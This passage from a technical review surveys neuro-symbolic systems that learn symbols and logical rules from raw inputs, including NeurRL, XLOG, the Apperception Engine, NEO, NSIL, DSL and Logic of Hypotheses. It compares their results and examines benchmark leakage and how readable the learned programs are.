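### Turning a time series into symbols

*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule network to measurements over time. Its system, NeurRL, uses a sliding window to cut each series into short snippets, encodes them and sorts them into five clusters, which it treats as patterns. It also divides the series into about ten regions and estimates which patterns dominate in each. This gives about 50 possible conditions of the form "pattern 2 occurs in region 1", from which the rule network builds its rules. The designer supplies the class of each series,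 the number of clusters and regions, and the length of the snippets, but no labels for the patterns.

One rule for heart signals classifies a series as positive if it drops between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. This rule has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.89. A rule for Italian electricity demand requires a low value around time points 18 to 19 and has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90. People can interpret such rules without a language model by marking the matching snippets on a plot of the series.

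Gao and colleagues tested NeurRL on 13 datasets from a public archive. The table gives results for four of them and the overall mean. BoW treats a series as a collection of recurring fragments, and SSSL learns fragments that distinguish the classes.

| Dataset | BoW | SSSL | NeurRL, extracted rules | NeurRL, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 62.0% | 79.2% | 96.4% | 100% |
| ECG (heart signals) | 95.5% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
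| Gun point | 92.5% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.3% |
| Italian power demand | 81.3% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Mean of all 13 | 80.1% | 85.9% | 84.2% | 89.1% |

The extracted rules were about as accurate as SSSL on average, which is a good result for rules that a person can read. They were five points less accurate than the network they came from, so the network uses information that the rules leave out. Training the clusters together with the rules raised accuracy on four of five datasets compared with ordinary clustering, and cut the running time by a factor of about two to ten.

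NeurRL's rules are simpler than γILP's. Each variable stands for a single snippet, and no condition relates two snippets (for example, "this rise is steeper than the fall before it"). The regions also have fixed positions, so a rule can miss the same event if it happens later.

### Learning what "close" means from video

Event recognition does need relations between objects. *XLOG*, a whitepaper by the company that develops the engine of that name, describes experiments on the CAVIAR surveillance videos. The designer supplies each person's coordinates, the activity of each person, such as "active" or "inactive", and a label for every frame stating whether two people are meeting. The system has to learn rules for meetings and train a small network to recognise when two people are close. One candidate rule is

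```
meeting(P,T) :- both_inactive(P,T), close(P,T).
```

where P is a pair of people and T a frame. If either person is not inactive, the rule doesn't apply and the network learns nothing from that frame. Otherwise, the rule predicts a meeting with the probability that the network assigns to "close". A frame labelled as a meeting therefore raises that probability for the coordinates in question, and any other frame lowers it.

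The search found the same two rules on all three splits that come with the data: people are meeting if they are close and both inactive, or close and both active. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 with the learned version of "close" and 0.79 with a hand-picked distance. The scores were identical on two splits, so the difference comes entirely from the third, where the learned version scored 0.79 and the hand-picked distance 0.68. This suggests that the network can replace the hand-picked distance in this setting, but doesn't establish that it improves on it.

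Replacing the hand-picked distance with a learned network failed when the rules had to determine when a meeting begins and ends, with the meeting assumed to continue in between. The hand-picked distance gave an F1 of 0.73, about the same as the published score for hand-written rules. With the network, F1 fell to 0.001, and the system found one of 1,833 meeting frames. The network had learned part of the concept. In the one test round that produced a rule, every pair it labelled as close was close, but it found only 27% of the close pairs. Each round contained only a few meeting starts, and in the other nine rounds the network detected closeness at too few of them for the search to accept the rule.

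### A leak in the benchmark

The whitepaper also reports that the CAVIAR data contain duplicates. The version that rule learners commonly use has 25 places where a meeting begins or ends. The company checked these against the original annotations and found that 21 were real, three were duplicates and one came from joining two clips. Two videos appeared in both the training file and the test file, and one video alone contributed 855 duplicated frames. A rule could therefore score well on the test by fitting scenes that were also in the training data.

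The company removed the duplicates and grouped related recordings so that no scene appeared in both training and test data. The F1 score for meetings then fell to zero. In nine of ten rounds, the search still chose the rule for two inactive people close together. Over all ten rounds, this rule identified none of the 1,812 meeting frames and produced 106 false alarms. The version that learns when meetings begin also scored zero.

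One group of related recordings contains 1,323 of the 1,812 meeting frames. When that group is in the training data, the search learns a rule that covers none of the other 489 frames. When the group is in the test data, no meetings in the training data fit the rule, so there is no basis for learning it. The same rule scores 0.89 when tested within the group.

These runs used the hand-picked distance instead of the learned version of "close", so the zero can't be due to poor perception by the network, and the encouraging result for the learned version comes only from the data with the leak. The cleaned data contain only 11 moments when a meeting begins, too few to show that meetings can't be learned. A rule for two people walking together kept an F1 of 0.45 on the same data.

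### What Popper learned from imperfect perception

Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, by contrast, supply some concept labels. Their network divides computer-generated scenes into slots and predicts the shape, colour, size and material of each object. In the main experiment, after training with concept labels for 15% of the images, it recognised 97.4% of sizes, 94.1% of materials, 84.1% of shapes and 78.7% of colours. Tiwari and colleagues then froze the network and passed its predictions to several rule learners, including Popper, an inductive logic programming system that uses each failed program to rule out others. The table gives F1 scores.

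| Hidden rule | Popper, true concepts | Popper, predicted concepts | Best other method, predicted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large red sphere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| There is a blue sphere and a yellow cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| There is a green metal cylinder or a yellow rubber cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| There are exactly two metal objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| All spheres are blue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

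Popper recovered the first three rules even though the network got about one colour in five wrong. A correct rule would normally still misclassify some pictures when the colours are wrong, so the perfect scores probably mean that Popper found the right rule, not that the whole system makes no mistakes. Popper failed on the last two rules because it could not express counting or "all" in this set-up. It also failed on them when given the true concepts, so perception was not the cause.

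Popper needed more accurate perception to learn relations between objects. With labels for 1% or 25% of the images, it could not learn "a blue sphere is in front of a yellow cube". It succeeded with labels for 75%, when the network recognised 89% of colours and located objects more precisely. A system without concept labels would have to reach similar accuracy through the rules alone, while those rules were still uncertain.

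### How much of this holds for real data?

There is little evidence beyond artificial data. NeurRL is the only system here that learned all its symbols and rules from real measurements using only task labels, and its rules contain no relations between objects. The table shows what each system received.

| System | Labels | Objects | Concepts and relations | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepObjectLog | sum or type of hand | maximum number supplied | list of classes supplied | supplied |
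| γILP, digits | examples of the target relation | one per image | facts about relations and number of clusters supplied | learned |
| γILP, Kandinsky patterns | class of each picture | cut out in advance | number of clusters supplied, names from a language model | learned |
| NeurRL | class of each series | snippet length and regions supplied | number of clusters supplied | learned |
| XLOG, video | event in each frame | people's coordinates supplied | activities supplied, "close" learned | learned |
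| Tiwari and colleagues | class of each picture, plus 15% of concept labels | maximum number supplied | list of concepts supplied | learned separately |

Colamonaco and colleagues also tested DeepObjectLog on everyday photographs, classified into ten classes by ten logical rules about people, cars, dogs and other objects. The system was again given the correct rules, and it started from a pretrained image network. Without object labels, it recognised some objects correctly, and its accuracy on the classes was about 59%, similar to a purely neural system's.

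The XLOG experiments include a much larger set of real data, the recorded movements of ships near Brest, with 3,548 meetings between vessels. The company tested only rule learning on these data, using relations it had computed in advance. The labels are artificial, because a hand-written rule produced them from the same recordings. The search recovered the main part of that rule and reached an F1 of 0.67, which rose to 0.997 when the company added a relation for how long the ships stayed together. This shows that the search works when it has enough examples and the right relations, but not that it can detect real meetings at sea.

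Tiwari and colleagues found that perception was the main obstacle on photographs of skin lesions. One rule combined two concepts, a diagnosis of melanoma and a location on the back. Two of the rule learners scored at least 0.99 when given the true concepts. When networks predicted the concepts, with concept labels for up to half of the images, no combination of network and rule learner scored above 0.14, mainly because the networks rarely recognised the location. One network raised the score to 0.91, but it needed concept labels for 75% of the images.

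## Can a system learn a program from observation alone, without task labels?

The systems described so far trained without concept labels, but they had task labels, such as a sum, a type of poker hand or the class of a time series. A recording of a game has neither kind of label, so a system has to learn from the recording itself by looking for symbols and rules that predict what happens next or explain how one scene turned into another.

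Learning without task labels makes trivial solutions more likely. If the network maps every image to the same symbol, the rule "nothing changes" predicts the whole recording. DeepProbLog reached a similar solution when it read every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. A second trivial solution is to copy the later scene and use the copy as the explanation, which is possible if the system can use that scene during its search.

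### Theories that explain a sequence

*Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) presents the Apperception Engine, which searches for a short logical theory that explains a sequence of observations. A theory consists of objects, predicates, initial facts, rules and constraints. Some rules apply within a time step, and others determine what is true at the next one. A fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. The rules generate a complete history from the initial facts, and this history must contain every observation.

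One example has two sensors, a and b, which are on or off over ten time steps, with some readings missing. This theory accounts for all the readings:

```
initially:  right(a,b), right(b,c), right(c,a), on(a), on(b), off(c)
right(X,Y), on(X)   =>  on(Y)
right(X,Y), off(X)  =>  off(Y)
```

The sign `=>` means "at the next step". The theory includes an invented third sensor, c, and arranges the three in a circle, where each takes its neighbour's previous state. Its length is 12, counting every initial fact and every condition or conclusion in a rule. An alternative with three invented predicates and no third sensor has a length of 16, so the engine would prefer the first. Both theories fill in the missing readings.

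An acceptable theory must meet four further conditions, which Evans and colleagues based on Kant's account of how the mind unifies experience:

- A chain of relations connects any two objects.
- Every predicate appears in a constraint, such as "each sensor is either on or off, but not both".
- Every state satisfies all the constraints and all the rules that apply within a time step.
- Whenever the conditions of a rule about change hold, its conclusion holds one step later.

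Rules also can't mention a particular object or moment. The engine therefore can't explain a sequence by writing one rule for each observation.

### Solving for the network and the theory together

For images, the engine uses a binary neural network, whose weights and outputs are all 0 or 1. A node outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs equal their weights. Such a network can be written as an answer set program, so a single solver can choose the weights and the rules together. If the network's output is ambiguous between two symbols, the engine passes "p or q" to the theory, which must determine which one applies. DSL and similar systems instead turn the program into numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

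The solver maximises this score:

```
score  =  −(length of the theory)  −  sum over all observations of log2(n)
```

Here n is the number of different images that share a symbol with the observed one. The theory predicts only the symbol, so if four images share it, each has a probability of one quarter and the penalty is two points.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, the hidden sequence is ababab. Each a appears as the bits 00 or 01 and each b as 10 or 11, so the engine might receive 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. The table compares two ways to explain this input.

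| | Two alternating symbols | One symbol for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 00 and 01 become p, 10 and 11 become q | all four become p |
| Theory | initially p; p => q; q => p | initially p |
| Length of theory | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of six observations | 6 × log2(2) = 6 | 6 × log2(4) = 12 |
| Score | −11 | −13 |

The correct theory leads by two points, and each further observation widens the lead by one. After only four observations, the two would have tied. At the other extreme, the network could give each of the four bit patterns its own symbol. That would reduce the second penalty to zero but require a longer theory, partly because 01 is followed once by 11 and once by 10.

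### What the engine learned from pixels

The main test of joint learning used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks around a grid. Each observation consisted of a noisy black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels and the direction of the player's move. Evans and colleagues gave the system the division of the image into 16 squares and the number of object types.

The engine learned a theory with 12 rules from one recording of 17 time steps. Four rules describe how the man moves, four define invented predicates such as "this block is being pushed north", and four describe how the pushed block moves. The theory predicts the result of every legal move on a map of any size, with any number of blocks, though it doesn't specify which moves are legal. Evans and colleagues wanted exact rules because small errors add up in long plans. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step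 has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

Most recordings did not contain enough information to learn the game. Three of the ten recordings led to theories that predicted the rest of their recording perfectly, and only one of those theories was correct for all maps. Learning from a single recording took 48 hours and 5 GB of memory.

In another experiment, the engine received six streams of bits without markers showing where one symbol ended and the next began. It tried several chunk lengths and numbers of symbols. The highest-scoring theory always predicted the held-out part of the stream correctly. In one example, a wrong chunk length produced a lower-scoring theory that nothing ever changes.

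### How raw was the input?

Evans and colleagues describe the engine as learning from raw input. Dai and Muggleton objected that it is very hard to optimise because it represents both the rules and the network's weights as logical statements. They added that noisy inputs such as MNIST images still required a fully pre-trained network.

The two sides agree on what happened in the experiments. *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)* (2022), a short version of the paper by Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, also reports that they used a pre-trained network for digits. They learned the network and theory together only when they did not assume a pre-trained network, as in Sokoban. For the digit sequences, the engine had to find the rule and resolve ambiguous digits, but it didn't have to learn what digits look like.

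The engine did resolve some images that were hard to read. One sequence of 15 images, written in groups of three, was 101, 111, 121, 131, 141, and the network gave the last image a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1. The engine's theory cycles through three cells, two that always contain 1 and a middle one that counts upwards, so under this theory the last image had to be a 1.

The Sokoban system did learn perception and rules together without task labels, but the perception was easy. Each square has 25 black-or-white pixels and belongs to one of three classes, whereas an MNIST image has 784 greyscale pixels and belongs to one of ten. The number of logical statements the solver must handle also grows exponentially with the length of the theory. Evans and colleagues expected even Atari games to require substantial further research.

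### Programs built from learned operations

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, use gradient descent instead of a solver. Their system, NEO, learns from pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after it. A hidden program of one or more operations produced each change, and nothing indicates which pairs share a program. NEO processes a pair as follows:

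1. An encoder, which has already learned to compress and reconstruct single observations, turns the "before" observation into a list of numbers called the state.
2. A second network compares the state with the "after" observation and picks a code from a fixed list. The codes have no meaning at the start of training.
3. A third network, the executor, changes the state according to that code.
4. NEO repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a limit and turns each resulting state back into an observation. It keeps the number of steps k with the lowest value of λᵏ × error.

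The chosen codes form the program. Training failed completely without a further penalty that keeps each intermediate state close to one the encoder could have produced from a real observation.

A low error doesn't show that NEO has found a rule, because step 2 uses the "after" observation. Baek and colleagues therefore test NEO by inferring a program from one pair and applying it to the "before" observation of a new pair with the same hidden program. In their simplest task, an object moves up, down, left or right on a grid. The table shows results for the hardest version, in which training covered only 11 programs of one to three moves.

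| System | Explains the given pair | Transfers, familiar programs | Transfers, new combinations | Transfers, 4 to 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous vector per program | 97.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| One code per program | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| NEO | 91.4% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| NEO, best of 64 sampled programs | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 90.7% |

The first column also refers to familiar programs. The system with a continuous vector explained nearly every pair but almost never transferred, which suggests that its vector described the result rather than the rule. A system with one code per program could reuse the programs it knew but not build new ones. NEO learned a code for each of the four directions, although only "up" appeared alone in training.

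Baek and colleagues attribute this partly to a preference for short programs, which requires λ to be above 1. But they list λ as 0.95 for this version of the task, which slightly favours longer programs. When they raised λ to 1.2, transfer to new combinations fell to 16.0%, because many codes then stood for whole sequences of moves. Short programs are a sign of good rules only if the operations are fixed, because a system that invents its own operations can shorten any program by making one operation do more.

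Two other tasks were harder. In one, the hidden operations multiplied a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. After training on a third of the combinations of up to three factors, NEO transferred only 3.8% of programs with four to six factors. Sampling 1,024 programs for each pair raised this to 52.4%, so NEO had probably learned useful operations but often chose the wrong ones. In the other, NEO had to explain edits to small photographs, such as rotations and changes in brightness. Its average pixel error on new combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the alternatives and 0.21 for leaving the photograph unchanged.

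### A harder test of transfer

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of learning. Each observation is a 15 × 15 grid with coloured objects. Each step of a hidden program selects one or more objects, such as the topmost one, and applies an operation, such as a rotation. The benchmark has eight levels with increasingly long programs, and each level provides 250,000 unlabelled training pairs.

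In each test task, a system sees two to five pairs that share a hidden program and must produce the result for a new grid with every cell correct. It moves on to the next level if it solves at least 80% of the tasks, and it can skip training on a level if it already meets this threshold. The score is the sum of the percentages of tasks solved at each level attempted, with a maximum of 800.

| System | One object, fixed operations | One object, new operations added | Two objects | Three objects |
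|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the pairs | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| One continuous vector per program | 15.9 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| One code per program | 52.5 | 54.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| NEO | 136.8 | 137.7 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no training on the pairs | 58 | 64 | 51 | 52 |

No system in the table passed Level 2. Only NEO passed Level 1, and only with one object, apparently in just two of three runs. With several objects, NEO did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was tested on 100 tasks per level and had only the examples in each task to learn from.

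On this benchmark, a system can also reproduce the examples without finding the rule. After adjusting its weights to the examples in each one-object task, the transformer reproduced all of them in 99.95% of tasks but got only 7.3% of the new grids right. NEO reproduced all the examples in 87.0% of one-object tasks and got 85.8% of the new grids right. With two objects, however, NEO got the new grid wrong in 47% of the tasks where it had reproduced every example, partly because it often applied the right operation to the wrong object. In one task, the examples fitted both "the first object" and "the rightmost object", and NEO's answer matched the wrong one.

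Baek and colleagues also tested a learner that received the true operations and ways of selecting objects. It passed all eight levels with one object and fixed operations, so discovering the operations seems to be the main obstacle there. With three objects, it failed Level 1, which means finding the right combination is also hard.

### Is a program of codes readable?

In the Apperception Engine's theory of Sokoban, the invented predicates have names like p3, but a reader can work out what they mean. One rule gives a block the property p3 when the man is above it and moves south, and another moves any block with p3 one square south. So p3 means "being pushed south". Evans and colleagues could also check that the rules hold on every map. They acknowledge that only people comfortable with logic programs can read such theories, and that longer theories are harder to read.

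A NEO program might be "code 4, code 4, code 2". A person can see how many steps it has and which ones repeat, and can replace one code with another to see what changes. But no rule defines code 4, and its meaning depends on what the executor, an ordinary neural network, does to a list of numbers. Baek and colleagues describe their programs as discrete and compositional in structure but continuous in execution, and warn that the learned operations may not match human concepts. To find out what the codes did, they ran each one on many inputs and compared the results with those of the true operations, which they knew because they had designed the task.

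The meaning of a code can also change within a program. In some examples from the benchmark, Baek and colleagues found that NEO rotated an object correctly but then moved it three cells instead of four or five. When they turned the rotated state into a picture, encoded that picture again and applied the same code, the distance was correct. In other examples, the same procedure turned a correct result into a wrong one. Baek and colleagues selected these examples, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Still, someone who has worked out what a code does on fresh images can't be sure that it does the same in the middle of a program.

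## What does a learned program show that a neural network does not?

Unlike NEO's codes, the rules of a logic program have definitions that a person can follow. Researchers expect this to let people ask a learned program new questions, find which part of a system caused an error, reuse parts of the system in another task, and check or change the rules before relying on them. There is some experimental evidence for each of these benefits, mostly from small artificial tasks.

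### Asking a program new questions

A hitting set contains at least one element from every set in a collection. For example, {1, 4} is a hitting set for the collection {1}, {1, 3}, {4}. The collection {1}, {2, 3}, {4} has no hitting set of two elements, because any hitting set must contain 1, 4 and either 2 or 3. Deciding whether a hitting set with at most k elements exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large collection.

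Cunnington and colleagues turned this into a learning task by replacing the numbers with pictures of the digits 1 to 5. Each collection had at most four pictures, and k was 2. NSIL trained on 1,502 collections labelled only "yes" or "no" and learned four rules (shown here with more descriptive variable names):

```
0 { hs(Slot,E) } 1.
hit(Set) :- hs(Slot,E), ss_element(Set,E).
:- ss_element(Set,E), not hit(Set).
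:- hs(Slot,E1), hs(Slot,E2), E1 != E2.
```

There are two slots because k is 2. The first line is a choice rule that allows any element in any slot. The second defines a set as hit if it contains an element from one of the slots. The third excludes solutions in which a set isn't hit, and the last prevents a slot from holding two different elements. The answer is "yes" if the program has at least one answer set.

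Every answer set also contains a hitting set, so a solver can list all the hitting sets, although no training label identified one. For the collection {1, 3}, {1, 4}, it would find {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {3, 4}. The rules also don't fix the number of slots, so with a third slot the same program would find {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} for the collection that had no solution before. A network with a single yes-or-no output offers no comparable way to list the sets or change k.

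Cunnington and colleagues compared the listed hitting sets with the true ones using the Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no entries that differ. The loss was 0.003 with handwritten digits and 0.150 with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The learned rules were correct, so the researchers attribute the errors to the network misreading pictures. It identified 99.3% of the digits correctly but only 89.7% of the clothing.

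At that rate, it would read all four pictures in a collection correctly about 65% of the time, but NSIL gave the right yes-or-no answer for 87% of the clothing collections. Some of its correct answers must therefore have come from collections with misread pictures. These errors can show up in the lists of hitting sets even when the yes-or-no answer is correct.

In a second version of the task, the answer was always "no" if a collection had at least three sets and any of them contained a 1. NSIL learned one more rule for this:

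```
:- ss_element(3,E), ss_element(Set,1).
```

Accuracy on clothing rose to 95%, although the network classified the pictures no more accurately than before (89.4%). The extra rule explains why. With three sets, a single picture classified as a 1 is enough for the answer "no", even if the network picked the wrong picture. Someone who couldn't read the rule could easily have mistaken the higher score for better perception.

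The designers supplied the relations, their names, the value of k and the division of the pictures into sets, so the program is readable partly because they chose a suitable vocabulary. NSIL still had to combine the relations correctly, and it also found the right rules in six further tests with irrelevant relations added.

### The same network without a program

Cunnington and colleagues also trained concept bottleneck networks on the same labels. These networks have a middle layer with one output for each concept value, and further layers compute the answer from those outputs. Training normally includes concept labels for the middle layer, but here it didn't. The part that processed the images was the same as in NSIL, and three layers of weights replaced the program.

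NSIL was more accurate on both the arithmetic tasks and the hitting sets. On the hitting sets, however, the bottleneck networks had no chance of learning the rule. Their last three layers had no non-linear step between them, so for a given arrangement of sets they could only add up one contribution from each picture. Consider four collections of three single-element sets:

| Collection | Hitting set of at most two elements? |
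|---|---|
| {1}, {1}, {3} | yes |
| {2}, {2}, {3} | yes |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | no |
| {2}, {1}, {3} | no |

Together, the two "yes" collections contain the same pictures in the same positions as the two "no" collections. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so no threshold can have both "yes" scores above it and both "no" scores below it. The other comparison network, an LSTM, didn't have this restriction, but it had to recognise pictures of brackets to locate the start and end of each set, while NSIL received that information as facts.

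In the arithmetic tasks, a person can look at a bottleneck network's middle layer and see which output is highest for each picture, but the rest of the computation is a series of weight matrices with no explicit rule for addition. Feeding in all 100 pairs of pure symbols and recording the answers would give a table like the one DSL learns, but this table might not describe the network's behaviour on real images. There, the middle layer may output 70% of one symbol and 30% of another, and the later layers can use the exact mixture as extra information about the image.

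### Which part made the mistake?

If a system separates perception from rules, one can calculate how often it should fail when the rules are perfect. Daniele and colleagues did this for the version of DSL that adds multi-digit numbers. Its digit network read 98.5% of images correctly. Adding two N-digit numbers means reading 2N images, so with perfect rules the whole sum should be right with a probability of about 0.985²ᴺ.

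| Digits per number | Images to read | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| 15 | 30 | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | practically 0% | 0.0% |

The measured values are all within one percentage point of the expected ones, so errors in the rules are unlikely. If one of the 200 cells in the table for the next digit were wrong, it would lower accuracy on two-digit numbers by only about one percentage point, which would be easy to miss. On 15-digit numbers, accuracy would fall to about 59%. A person can also check the cells directly for such an error.

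Accuracy on whole answers was zero for 1,000-digit numbers, but 96.5% of the digits in those answers were right. Each digit of the answer depends on two images, and the chance of reading both correctly is 97.0%. Wrong carries can account for the remaining errors.

The same calculation helps to compare systems. DeepStochLog, which starts with the correct rules, got 92.7% of four-digit sums right, which corresponds to reading 99.1% of images correctly. DSL's lower score of 88.9% therefore points to its digit network and not to its learned tables, so someone who wanted to improve DSL on this task would work on the network.

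This method trains without concept labels but needs some for testing, because the 98.5% figure comes from images whose digits are known.

### Reusing one part in a new task

After training DSL on addition, Daniele and colleagues kept the digit network, replaced the table with an empty one, and trained the system on subtraction with a single example for each of the 100 pairs of digits. It reached 98.1% accuracy after 300 epochs, which took little more than a second in total. They didn't have to freeze the digit network, because its confidence was already high and so nearly all the updates changed the table.

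The result shows that the network had learned to distinguish digits in general, not only to produce sums. But it makes the new task look slightly easier than it would be in practice, because someone has to know which digits the images show to pick one example for each pair. A random sample of 100 examples would cover only about 63 of the 100 pairs, and covering all of them would take about 520 examples on average.

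Meta_Abd reused a program as well as a network in the image-sorting experiment by Dai and Muggleton. The input is a list of pictures of different digits, and the system has to rank them from largest to smallest. Meta_Abd learned this in two stages:

1. From fewer than 20 lists that were already in order, it learned a program for "sorted" and a network that compares two images. A list is sorted if the relation computed by the network holds between its first two images and the rest of the list is sorted as well.
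2. It then learned to sort by trying different orders of the images until one satisfied "sorted". The comparison network continued to train during this stage.

The training setup did not specify whether the network should learn "greater than" or "less than". NeuralSort, the baseline, has a built-in differentiable approximation of sorting. Both systems were trained on lists of five images, and the table shows how often each one put a whole list in the right order.

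| Images in the list | Meta_Abd | NeuralSort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 80.5% |

Meta_Abd's lead was largest on lists longer than those in training. This is good evidence that a learned predicate can serve as background knowledge for a later task. The comparison doesn't measure how much the reuse helped, because it is with a different system rather than a version of Meta_Abd that had to learn everything at once.

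Reading the program also reveals that it sorts by trial and error, a weakness that the accuracy figures don't show. This method is slow because seven images have 5,040 possible orders. Dai and Muggleton chose it to give both systems similar background knowledge, and they note that Meta_Abd could learn a faster method from stronger background knowledge.

### Changing the rules

A person who understands a rule can also correct it. *Logic of Hypotheses* presents a language, LoH, that lets an expert specify some parts of a rule and leave others open. Square brackets mark an open choice, so "[a, b] and c" can become either "a and c" or "b and c". Training picks one option from each pair of brackets and adjusts the perception network at the same time.

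The test was an invented task about wildfires. Each of 2,048 examples consisted of a simulated aerial image, seven facts such as whether it was windy, and a label for high or low risk. The true rule was:

```
fuel     =  forest or (dry_vegetation and wind)
dryness  =  low_humidity or (high_temperature and not rained)
trigger  =  lightning or not isolated or power_lines
risk     =  fuel and dryness and trigger
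```

The network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation in the images without labels for either. The amount of expert knowledge varied between four versions of the task:

- The expert supplies the whole rule.
- The expert offers several candidates for each of the three parts, and training picks one of each.
- The expert supplies the fuel rule, and training selects the others from a pool.
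- The expert supplies a pool of 15 candidates, 12 of them wrong, and training decides which to keep.

In the last version, each candidate appears as "[rule, true]". If training picks "true", the candidate has no effect on the result.

Versions of LoH given more expert knowledge performed better, over 20 runs each. This shows that LoH can combine partial knowledge with learning, which most of the other systems can't easily do. The experiment doesn't test how well real experts would correct a learned rule, because the researchers wrote the candidate rules themselves and always included the right ones.

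Some changes wouldn't require any training. If a region buried its power lines, someone could delete "or power_lines" from the rule and leave everything else unchanged. In an ordinary network, the influence of power lines may be spread over many weights, and the usual remedy would be to retrain it on new data.

Cunnington and colleagues suggest that readable rules may also reveal bias and provide some assurance about a system's future predictions. They do not present this as an experimental result, and they add that a system in use would still need monitoring, for example in case the incoming data change.

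### Do the rules describe what the network does?

Checking a rule is useful only if the system follows it. Many rule-learning networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 during training, and someone must round these values afterwards to get rules. The rounded rules can produce different outputs from the network.

Suppose a weight of 0.6 selects a condition whose degree of truth is 0.7. If "and" means multiplication, the network's result is 0.42, which counts as false because it is below 0.5. But rounding both numbers first turns them into 1, so the extracted rule gives "true". If "and" means taking the minimum, the result is 0.6, so the network and the rule both give "true". LoH uses minimum and maximum throughout, and *Logic of Hypotheses* proves that its rounded rules then always give the same answer as the trained formula.

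In a visual version of tic-tac-toe, one method performed much worse once its values were rounded to extract rules. Each board consisted of nine handwritten digits, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square, and the only label was whether X had won. Differentiable Logic Networks, which learn a logical operation for each node, had an F1 score of 0.96 before rounding. Their extracted rules scored 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.39 for always predicting the most common outcome. LoH scored 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the form of its rules, and its score did not drop after rounding.

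The correct formula for tic-tac-toe lists the eight lines in which X can win. The better version of LoH found this exact formula in four of 30 runs. In most of the other runs, its rules were readable and very accurate but not the real rules. Someone who knows the game could find the mistakes by comparing the rules with the eight lines, but this is harder in a domain where nobody knows the right rules in advance.

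### What the program leaves unexplained

Even a faithful set of rules explains only the step from symbols to answer. In the hitting set task, the program shows why a picture of a coat, once read as element 3, leads to the answer "yes", but not why the coat was read as element 3. The perception network makes that decision, and it is as opaque as any other network of its kind.

How much a learned program explains depends on how much of the task it performs. In digit addition, the program does all the arithmetic. In image sorting, the program contains a readable definition of "sorted", but that definition relies on a network that compares two images directly, so the concept of one number being larger than another exists only in the network's weights.

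A correct answer from a correct program is also weak evidence that the network has recognised the right things. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) examined networks trained through expert-written programs. Some of these networks reported symbols that didn't appear to be present in the image but led the program to the right answer, which the paper calls "symbol hallucination". In one example from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the network misjudged the size of an object, but the answer was still right because the program ignored that object. Someone who read only the program's reasoning would miss the error, because it is in the symbols the network gave the program.

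### Giving the symbols names

Learned symbols are also arbitrary, as with the rule learner that mapped pictures of the digit n to 9 − n. Someone has to work out which symbol stands for which digit before DSL's rules are readable.

Daniele and colleagues use a confusion matrix for this, a table that counts how often the network assigns each symbol to each true digit. In their example, symbol 0 stands for 4 and symbol 1 for 7. Part of such a matrix might look like this, with invented counts for 100 images of each digit and the other symbols left out:

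| True digit | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| 4 | 98 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 99 | 1 |

Each row has one large number, which identifies the symbol for that digit. For the full matrix, the procedure orders the columns to make the diagonal total as large as possible. It then reorders the rows and columns of the learned addition table in the same way. The cell for symbols 0 and 1 contains 11, which looks wrong until the reordering matches those symbols to the digits 4 and 7, whose sum is 11.

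The confusion matrix requires images with known digits, so this step uses concept labels even though training did not. A few are enough if the network is accurate. If it reads 99.4% of digits correctly, one labelled image per digit would name all ten symbols correctly about 94% of the time. With three images per digit and a majority vote, mistakes would be very rare. The tic-tac-toe experiment needed the same kind of check. The researchers named the network's three outputs X, O and blank by looking at which digits each output responded to.

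For addition, a person could also use the table to guess which digit each symbol stands for. If the cell for symbol 0 plus itself contains 8, symbol 0 is probably a 4. This assumes that the symbols stand for digits, which the labelled images are meant to confirm.

In the basic hitting set task, the rules cannot show which name belongs to which digit, because they treat all five elements alike. Swapping the names 2 and 5 everywhere would leave every yes-or-no label the same. The high accuracy that Cunnington and colleagues report for single digits must therefore depend on some other information about the names. That information may come from the order of the pictures, since the elements of each set always appeared in ascending order.

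A confusion matrix can also show that no consistent set of names exists. If the network gave pictures of 4 and 9 the same symbol, that symbol's column would contain two large numbers, and no reordering of the columns could put both on the diagonal.

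## When do the task labels fix what the concepts and rules mean?

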